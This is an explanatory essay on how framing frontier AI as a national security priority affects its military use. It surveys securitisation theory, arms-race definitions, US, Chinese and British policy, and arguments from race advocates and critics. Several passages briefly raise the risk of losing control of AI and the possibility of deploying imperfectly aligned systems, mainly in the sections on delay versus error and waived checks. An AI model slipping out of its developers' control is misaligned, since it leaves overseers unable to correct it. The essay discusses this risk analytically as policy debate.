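# Militarisation risk when frontier AI is developed as a national security priority

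## What it means to treat frontier AI as a national security matter

The US, Chinese and British governments describe the most capable AI systems as a matter of national security, and the companies that build them increasingly do too. Critics argue that this framing speeds up military use of AI, sacrifices international cooperation for advantage, and changes the incentives of companies and officials. Defenders reply that the rivalry between states is real regardless of the framing, and that democracies run a greater risk if they refuse to arm themselves with AI. Both sides use terms such as "militarisation" and "arms race" loosely, and defining them resolves some of the disagreement.

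Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that developers build on them. The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines it similarly, as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. A model that meets this definition one year may be ordinary two years later. Some writers also make potential danger part of the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, uses the term for highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have dangerous capabilities.

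Frontier AI is dual-use, meaning its development has both military and civilian applications (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). In *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, the policy researcher Elif Davutoğlu lists intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, logistics, the coordination of autonomous systems and strategic simulation among the possible uses of large language models. She adds that models sold for civilian purposes adapt easily to defence work.

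National security framing means describing AI development mainly as a matter of protecting the state or beating a rival state. A government that lists security as one of several reasons for caring about AI is not using this framing. Militarisation is the growing use of AI by armed forces and the growing influence of military aims on how people build it. Either can happen without the other. An army can adopt AI quietly, citing efficiency, and a minister can discuss AI almost entirely in terms of national security while the armed forces don't use it.

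### Three degrees of militarisation

In the mildest degree, armed forces use a commercial model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and to adapt commercial or open-source products wherever they can.

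A further degree is to build or customise a model for military work, so that military purposes shape the product as well as its use. Trump's memorandum also allows agencies to deploy customised systems or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

Military aims can also steer civilian development when the military is not a customer. China's State Council set out a policy of this kind in 2017 under the name of civil-military integration, calling for two-way conversion of military and civilian research results and shared innovation resources. Davutoğlu argues that the United States has a counterpart. It has not nationalised its AI companies, she says, but export controls on chips and early government access to new models keep the companies' growth within limits set by the state. This interpretation is difficult to test. Export controls clearly affect who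 can buy chips, but it takes more evidence to show that they change what an American company chooses to build.

The degrees also overlap. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A military that buys a commercial model on those terms also gains some control over it.

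A chatbot that helps soldiers with leave requests and travel claims counts as military use because an armed force uses it, but it is a marginal case. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine. An army that uses electricity to light its barracks has not militarised electricity. The number of soldiers with chatbot accounts is therefore a poor measure of how far AI has entered the conduct of war. It may be a better measure of dependence, since the same contract and secure network can later be used to bring the model into intelligence work.

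Using a model to rank targets counts as militarisation, whoever made the model. This includes officers giving surveillance reports to a commercial model and asking for a ranked list, as well as a contractor training a military model for the job. It still counts if a human officer approves every strike. Human approval bears on how much autonomy a weapon system may have, a separate question that the Pentagon governs through Directive 3000.09. Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update that directive.

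Protecting model files from theft is harder to classify. The files hold a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to create it. For that reason the Biden White House classed weights as "critical technical artifacts" and defined "AI security" as the protection of AI systems from attack, theft and damage. Trump's memorandum offers willing companies shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and joint exercises in which testers attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. These are security measures rather than militarisation, because none of them puts a model to military use. But the officials in charge of the offer include the Secretary of War and the director of the National Security Agency, so a company that accepts their help begins a working relationship with the defence establishment.

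### How an issue becomes a security issue

In international relations, *securitisation* is the process by which an issue leaves ordinary politics and people come to accept it as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in the 1990s, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to the United States. The theory has five parts: a speaker, a thing to be protected (the "referent object"), a threat to that thing's survival, the exceptional measures the speaker wants, and an audience that accepts or rejects them.

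The final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published in 2021, opens with a good example of treating AI as a national security matter. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, address the President and Congress. They want to protect American prosperity, security and welfare from AI-enabled attack and from China's ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. They call for "whole-of-nation action", including a new White House technology council and $40 billion for research, and write that this was no time to worry about deficit spending.

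Governments routinely set up councils and fund research, so the letter's demands are fairly modest despite its alarming language. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a more exceptional measure, a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Calling either of these securitisation leaves open whether the danger is real. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress, the term means only that a portrayal of danger has persuaded its audience.

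They also distinguish two kinds of security language from ordinary politics, and the theft of model weights can be discussed in all three ways. In threat language, a named enemy is about to steal the model and survival is at stake, which justifies secrecy or unconstrained action. In risk language, weak protection is a condition that could lead to harm from many directions, and the remedy is precaution, such as a security standard with a safety margin. In ordinary politics, officials weigh better protection against other goods, such as open research and cheaper products. Many proposals for AI need only ordinary politics. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers, for example, already report test results to regulators without appeals to national survival.

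Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 official, expert and press texts to see which language American institutions use. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentioned China 696 times, militarisation accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. They attribute the difference mainly to institutional mandate and treat the party in power as a possible but unproven explanation. The researchers chose all 25 texts, and the figures describe vocabulary but cannot show its effects. Many of the scientific statements in the sample presented humanity as what needed protection, a framing scholars call macrosecuritisation.

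### Security dilemma, technology race, arms race

Suppose one state automates its air defences so that they react faster. Its rival cannot be sure that this speed will never be used in an attack, so it automates too. The first state now faces a quicker opponent and automates further. Both have spent money and handed more decisions to machines, and neither is safer. This is a security dilemma: one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in response. Scharre, who takes the idea from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, thinks this is the most accurate description of military competition in AI.

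Some military purchases are worthwhile despite the security dilemma. Scharre cites Charles Glaser's caution that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance by deterring an attack, and that the trouble lies in how the rival responds. The dilemma is most severe where attack is easier than defence, or where nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI clearly raises the second problem, but the evidence on the first is mixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points to Ukraine, where cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured assaults, an advantage for the defender that should steady relations between rivals.

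"Arms race" has a narrower meaning, for which Scharre uses a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Two or more states must be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. They must also raise military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race growth exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre found that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry, but that AI did not meet the spending condition. An estimate for fiscal year 2020 put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to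 the military whose organisation best absorbs the technology.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Wallace's test concerns the rate of growth, and a small share of a budget can grow very fast. Private companies also pay for most AI development, so a defence budget includes what the military pays for access but omits most of the development cost. Scharre replies that private investment goes mostly to things other than weapons. That is right, but a contract can bring a dual-use model into weapons work.

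Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications. Many prefer the term "technology race", meaning a contest to develop a technology and adopt it across the whole economy. Such a race can still decide who holds military power. Scharre notes that by 1900, after a century of industrialisation, Europe had 62% of the world's manufacturing output, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of its land. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that secrecy and technology controls around AI have not reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

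### How governments came to talk this way

In its July 2017 AI plan, China's State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 (*China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, translated by DigiChina, 2017). The council wanted AI to strengthen national defence, but it gave at least as much space to industry, health care and an ageing population. It also justified the plan by pointing to developed countries that were already treating AI as a means of protecting national security.

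Four years later, Schmidt and Work in turn pointed to China, writing that its plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". But they left room for joint efforts with partners on projects such as vaccines.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced rules to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips "used in military applications". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that the bureau also linked the controls to an aim stated weeks earlier by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. That aim is broader than denying a rival particular military uses, and it has no obvious stopping point.

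Biden's October 2024 memorandum was the first national security memorandum on AI. Its premise was that advances at the frontier "will have significant implications for national security and foreign policy" (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI*, 2024). The memorandum mixed threat and risk language. It warned of losing ground to strategic competitors, but also made international AI governance one of three objectives and asked the State Department for guidance on engaging with competitors.

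Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but said it would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the research group AI Now criticised the change as a turn towards defence use. The announcement only partly supports that reading, because assessing risks with a defence laboratory is different from supplying a model to an army. The institute now sits in the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific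 understanding of the risks. On this evidence, the renaming clearly frames AI as a security matter, but it is doubtful that it amounts to militarisation.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* quotes Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, objected that this treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 brought the same urgency to the armed forces. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's civilian head, has argued that "speed wins".

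In June 2026, Trump issued NSPM-11, which rescinded Biden's memorandum and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Readers disagree about whether this made US policy more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from prioritising caution to prioritising rapid adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum together with an executive order on AI security from the same week and sees a government becoming more careful after a period of giving companies a free hand. The memorandum partly supports each reading, since it requires both rapid adoption and rigorous testing. The change is clearer on international matters, where Biden's objective of building global AI governance has no counterpart in the new public text, which calls only for a State Department strategy to engage allies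 and partners against foreign AI threats.

A chronology like this cannot show whether talk of a race led to the policies that followed it, because the same rivalry could have produced both. Critics therefore need to show that the framing has effects of its own, and they claim three. They say it brings AI into military use faster than military need or the models' reliability would justify. They say it leads governments to give up agreements with rivals that would have made both sides safer, for the sake of an advantage that may not last. And they say it lets companies profit from loosening their own limits on military use and makes moving slowly riskier for officials than making a mistake.

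## The case for putting frontier AI at the service of national defence

People who want democracies to put frontier AI to military use argue from five premises. They hold that AI will change the balance of military power, that rivals will build it whatever one country does, and that democracies should lead. They also hold that the state must draw on private companies because those companies have the capability, and that delay does more harm than error.

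The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) put forward an early version of all five in 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most dramatic version in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defended a more qualified version since 2024. Two defence contractors, Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took the argument to the public and to Congress. The Trump administration accepts most of the premises but draws different conclusions, above all about chips.

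### AI will change the balance of military power

The modest version of this premise is about speed and does not require AI to be cleverer than people. NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) said that human operators could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles without help from machines. It warned that the United States could lose its military-technical edge within a decade if its armed forces did not adopt AI faster, and predicted that intelligence work would gain more from AI than any other national security mission.

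In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage that a lead in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could bring. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, because billions of automated researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that such a lead might even defeat nuclear weapons, if better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of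 interceptors for every incoming missile.

Amodei expects something similar from what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he imagines 100 million of these geniuses, with ten million working on weapons research, ten million on drone manufacture and ten million on intelligence. A nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. His claim about nuclear weapons in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is more cautious, saying only that nobody can be sure the deterrent would hold.

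The argument depends on a few years' lead in AI producing superior equipment, but the Gulf War shows only what such equipment does once soldiers have it. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), rejects the nuclear claim in particular, arguing that no country could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions and that the defender could answer with decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons.

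### Rivals will build it whatever one country does

The NSCAI described China as organised, resourced and determined to win. Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which criticises the idea of such a race. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites the Chinese military's purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

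In 2024, Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models as level with those of second-tier American labs, and he expected China to make an all-out effort only once the Communist Party's leaders grasped what AI could do. He argued that China could then catch up in two ways. It could outbuild the United States, having added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total. It could also steal the key algorithms or a finished model, because security at American labs was very weak.

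Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty to restrain both sides would fail, and contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. Each superpower then kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained it little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a side could win by cheating, and neither could trust the other to comply. The NSCAI was more open to agreements. It called a global ban on autonomous weapons neither feasible nor in America's interest at the time, but it wanted talks with competitors about crisis stability and a commitment from Russia and China that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

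This premise is hard to reconcile with export controls. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and says China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. If he is right, American policy strongly affects what China can build. His position makes sense only if the premise means that China will try regardless, while the United States can influence how far it gets. Critics also press him on the separate question of whether American efforts to stay ahead make China try harder.

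### It is better that democracies lead

Amodei proposed an alliance of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw "no strong reason to believe" that AI would favour democracy and peace by itself (quoted in Corr, 2025, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*), so democracies would have to bring that about. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes the plan, reproduces its central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority (Amodei's "stick") and share AI's benefits with countries that backed the coalition (his "carrot"). Eventually its adversaries would find it better to stop competing than to face a stronger opponent.

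The plan had changed somewhat by June 2026. Coalition members would still share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, and they would defend each other with AI. But they would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Amodei now hopes that the whole world will eventually join, with each state keeping authority over its own affairs.

Aschenbrenner favours democracies because he thinks an obedient robotic army and police force could make a dictatorship permanent. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but machines might not. He says this worry does not depend on Western values being better. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers political systems that can correct their mistakes.

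Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also argue that a lead makes AI safer. Aschenbrenner reasons that a two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months to make sure its systems were under control, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. Anthropic thinks democracies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and warns that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing. The argument works only if the leader uses its lead for safety. Tegmark doubts that it could devote enough of the lead to safety, because he expects the race to produce human-level AI before anyone knows how to control it.

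Amodei attaches conditions to his support for arming democracies. He compares military AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and require great caution with fully autonomous weapons. Karp presents a starker choice, saying in a remark quoted by Transformer that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do.

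### Private companies hold the capability

The NSCAI found that a shortage of digital talent was the greatest obstacle to making the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies ready for AI. Schmidt and Work wrote that the government could not do this alone and needed committed partners in industry.

Karp treats that need as an obligation. In April 2026 Palantir posted *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of a book by Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. The summary argues that the technology industry has a "moral debt" to the United States for making its success possible, and that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the country. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had drawn 32 million views, and that it faulted engineers for spending decades on apps and social media while contributing little to defence. An extract from the book calls for a new Manhattan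 Project that would join the government with technology companies.

Aschenbrenner likewise writes that AI labs have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies, and he goes further by proposing that the government take over the leading labs. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of the essay's forecasts, finds that they were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls came instead of the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

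Several of these advocates stand to gain if their argument is accepted. Transformer reports that Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". Aschenbrenner later founded a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. These interests are a good reason to check a figure like Wang's against a source with no financial stake, though they don't make the argument wrong.

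### Delay costs more than error

Schmidt and Work borrow Henry Kissinger's dilemma that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. The NSCAI added that advances in AI build on one another and favour whoever moves first. Amodei describes how each generation of AI could help design the next, so that a country with an early lead may pull steadily further ahead. Wang told Congress that the country quickest to bring new technology into war-fighting wins.

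The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race to general AI could be steadier, provided that it was also more transparent. She thinks the danger lies in the long period before general AI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. Transparency is a lot to ask of states that think a secret lead could be decisive. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the problem, because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners.

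The defenders disagree about how much error to accept. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. The NSCAI wanted better testing first, so that commanders would have "justified confidence" in their systems. Amodei wants compulsory third-party tests and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to move quickly now so that it will be able to slow down later.

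### Chips and timelines

The sharpest dispute within this camp is over selling chips to China. Amodei wants tighter export controls, and compares selling such chips to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. He argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China every incentive to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agrees with him.

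The split does not follow party lines. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, supports Trump's policy of "AI dominance" but also calls for stronger controls on chips, cloud computing and chip-making equipment. Anthropic supports its position with an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures suggest that China cannot soon replace the chips it is unable to buy. They have less bearing on Sacks's longer-term worry that the controls give China a reason to build a rival industry.

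Views on chips depend partly on whether people think general AI is near. Those who expect it within a few years will want to deny China the means to build it during that time, while those who expect a long commercial contest will want customers. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, and Aschenbrenner had pointed to about 2027. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent general AI a distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". His claim has since become harder to defend, because by June 2026 Amodei was reporting that models wrote most of the code at major AI companies. Mahmood writes that AI may greatly speed up weapons research in one year or in ten, and that the government should prepare for either.

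### Soldiers, deterrence and elected authority

The case for giving the military frontier AI is also moral. A state owes good equipment to the people it sends into danger, and it owes its citizens protection. Schmidt and Work appeal to this duty when they say that national security personnel should have the best technology in the world to defend themselves and the country. The duty is strong, but it also requires testing that the equipment works, because a model that misidentifies a target puts soldiers and civilians at risk.

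The argument from deterrence is that strength keeps the peace. Aschenbrenner credits American military and economic preeminence with the peace and freedom his generation enjoys. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win the AI race, it should offer China a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

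This argument supports a moderate military lead better than the overwhelming one Aschenbrenner describes. Deterrence works when a rival believes it will be safe if it does not attack. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to strike before that happens, and Aschenbrenner himself calls the early incentives for a first strike "tremendous".

The last argument is that elected authorities should decide what the armed forces may do with AI, because voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. A company that makes this decision sets defence policy without a mandate. Amodei concedes that AI companies lack the legitimacy of a state. But he concludes that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control, and he would let courts or a legal review panel hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. Elected authority includes legislatures, and courts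 constrain it, so the argument supports public control of military AI but does not show that a defence ministry should have the final word.

### Which premises evidence can settle

Three of the premises are factual claims that evidence can test. Wars and exercises in which one side has better models can help show whether AI will change military power. China's spending and military orders can help show whether rivals will build it regardless, especially if either rises or falls after American decisions. A government-built model that matched the commercial ones would weaken the claim that the state needs private suppliers.

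The claim that democracies should lead is a value judgement, and few people in this debate reject it outright. But it depends on the factual claims that democratic governments will not turn AI on their own citizens and that a leading country will use its lead to be careful. Whether delay is worse than error is partly a factual question and partly a value judgement. Evidence can show how often models fail and how quickly a rival is catching up, but people who agree on those estimates may still disagree about how many accidents a country should risk to avoid falling behind.

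Some policies also rest on stronger premises than others. The case for an army buying a model to sort intelligence reports rests only on the NSCAI's modest claim about speed and the fact that companies make the best models. The case for racing to a lead large enough to dictate terms to China assumes that AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner argues, that treaties would fail and that the winner would act with restraint. Evidence against a decisive advantage would undermine the case for such a race but not the case for most military purchasing.

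## The case that the framing itself creates the danger

The defenders take the rivalry as given and ask how democracies should conduct it, while their critics examine how talk of a race affects the people who hear it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. They wrote the paper soon after China announced its goal of leading the world in AI, and they accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy.

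Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their paper, warns that developers may treat ethical considerations as impediments and drop them, and that research groups may stop talking to one another. Talk can also start a race if a rival hears it and decides to compete. An actual race rewards companies and governments for cutting corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. The AI Now Institute, summarising the paper, includes cyberattacks and the targeting of AI personnel among the possible forms of aggression.

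Each of these risks has to be assessed with different evidence. Proof that China is not racing would ease fears of an actual race but make the other two worries more serious, because American officials would then be taking risks to win a race China had not entered.

### A fiction that can come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made a stronger claim in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed and promoted the story that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the argument more fully. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story circulate almost exclusively in the West. On this account, the real race to general AI is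 mostly between American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh applies the word "fiction" only to the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. China and the United States could compete hard over chips, exports and military software without either pursuing such a lead.

He calls the fiction dangerous because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In a bank run, for example, depositors who think a sound bank is failing withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, make the same argument about AI and say that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma.

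### From a named rival to waived checks

Critics argue that naming a rival sets off a chain of events. Officials accept that the matter is urgent and waive checks they would normally apply. The rival sees this and responds, and the first country treats the response as proof that it was right to worry.

Transformer gives an early example of the first step. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

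China did announce its own ambitions in 2017, and a government that ignored them would have been negligent. The critics mostly accept this, but they object to treating a plan to lead an industry as a plan to dominate the world. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that people usually declare an arms race to press for spending, criticise incumbents or call for measures to reduce the risks. Critics of the race themselves use the term for the last of these purposes.

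Whether the urgency is justified also depends on whether AI is as important a weapon as the atomic bomb, and whether the present rivalry resembles a world war or a long contest for advantage. The Lowy Institute uses the bomb to illustrate both questions. The Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference during the Cold War.

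Arbel and Tokson think the urgency is misplaced because the race has no finish line and the leader's knowledge spreads to its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. In such cases, a leader that speeds up helps its rivals speed up too. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage lies in industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how.

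Their argument is weakest if AI can improve itself, because a small lead might then grow. They reply that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would hold the leader back, so competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. This forecast gets harder to rely on as AI does more of the work of building AI.

Critics can quote Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two of the race's best-known advocates, on the third step, the waiving of checks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper written with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and quoted at length in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warned that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Chatham House (2023) described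 a milder version, in which a state sidesteps some of its ethical principles because an advantage seems urgent enough, or keeps them only as a means of getting ahead.

When President Trump returned to office in 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required basic safety reporting from developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats such decisions as deliberately sacrificing regulation for speed. But Trump had said before taking office that he wanted to rescind the order, so the AI race may have been a justification for a decision he would have made anyway.

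A defender can also argue that security attention brings oversight. Armed forces test equipment before they depend on it, and Biden's 2024 memorandum committed the government to protecting human rights, civil liberties and safety. Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, replies that it was unclear how the government would do this. He writes that the memorandum made ever-greater use of AI the default. It told the intelligence agencies to consider whether particular uses were constitutional, but did not thoroughly examine when, or how far, they should adopt AI at all.

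This step is therefore less uniform than the critics' chain implies. Trump's 2026 memorandum also requires rigorous testing, and the issue is whether a bad result can stop a deployment when a rival seems close. Arbel and Tokson ask for little more than testing that can do this. They agree that an American lead is worth having, and want the government to weigh its costs and benefits as it does for prescription drugs, power plants and cars.

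### How the rival's response becomes proof

Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is plausible that American race talk weakens the people in China who would urge caution, even if it changes nobody's mind about the United States.

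A government's actions probably matter more than its words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's responses. In this scenario, a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The critics also have some laboratory support, since players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reacted to their opponents' moves and to whether they were ahead or behind.

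The most serious objection to this argument is that China may be racing anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the logic behind this objection as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A country that takes its rival's choice as fixed should race, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races.

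Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race and that each can influence the other's choice. In their scoring, a country that races gets 2 points if its rival races too. A country that holds back gets 3 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. If racing always provokes the rival to race, then holding back scores better on average only if the rival reciprocates more than two times in three.

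The exact threshold matters little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the ranking of the outcomes. They also think racing is worse than its advocates assume, since it raises the risk of preventive war and of losing control of AI. If a race between both countries were worth only 1 point, restraint would be the better choice whenever the chance of the rival reciprocating was above one in three. The case for restraint therefore depends on both how likely China is to reciprocate and how dangerous a race would be. People who think the danger is remote will need a good deal of evidence that China would reciprocate.

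DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung" American companies. If Arbel and Tokson are right about o1, an American advance had helped produce the Chinese model that Sacks then cited as a reason for America to go faster.

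Sacks still had a point: R1 was real evidence that Chinese companies could build strong models quickly. It was much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state wanted, because a company can copy a successful product without any plan for world domination. Governments have made similar inferences from each other's plans, as the Chinese plan of 2017 and Schmidt and Work's letter of 2021 show.

### The military-AI complex

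A related argument concerns the organisations that benefit while the threat lasts. In his 1961 farewell address, President Eisenhower warned that the arms industry and the military establishment, which he called the military-industrial complex, could together acquire power that voters had not given them. Frazier, a law scholar, argued within weeks of Biden's 2024 memorandum that it would create a similar "military-AI complex".

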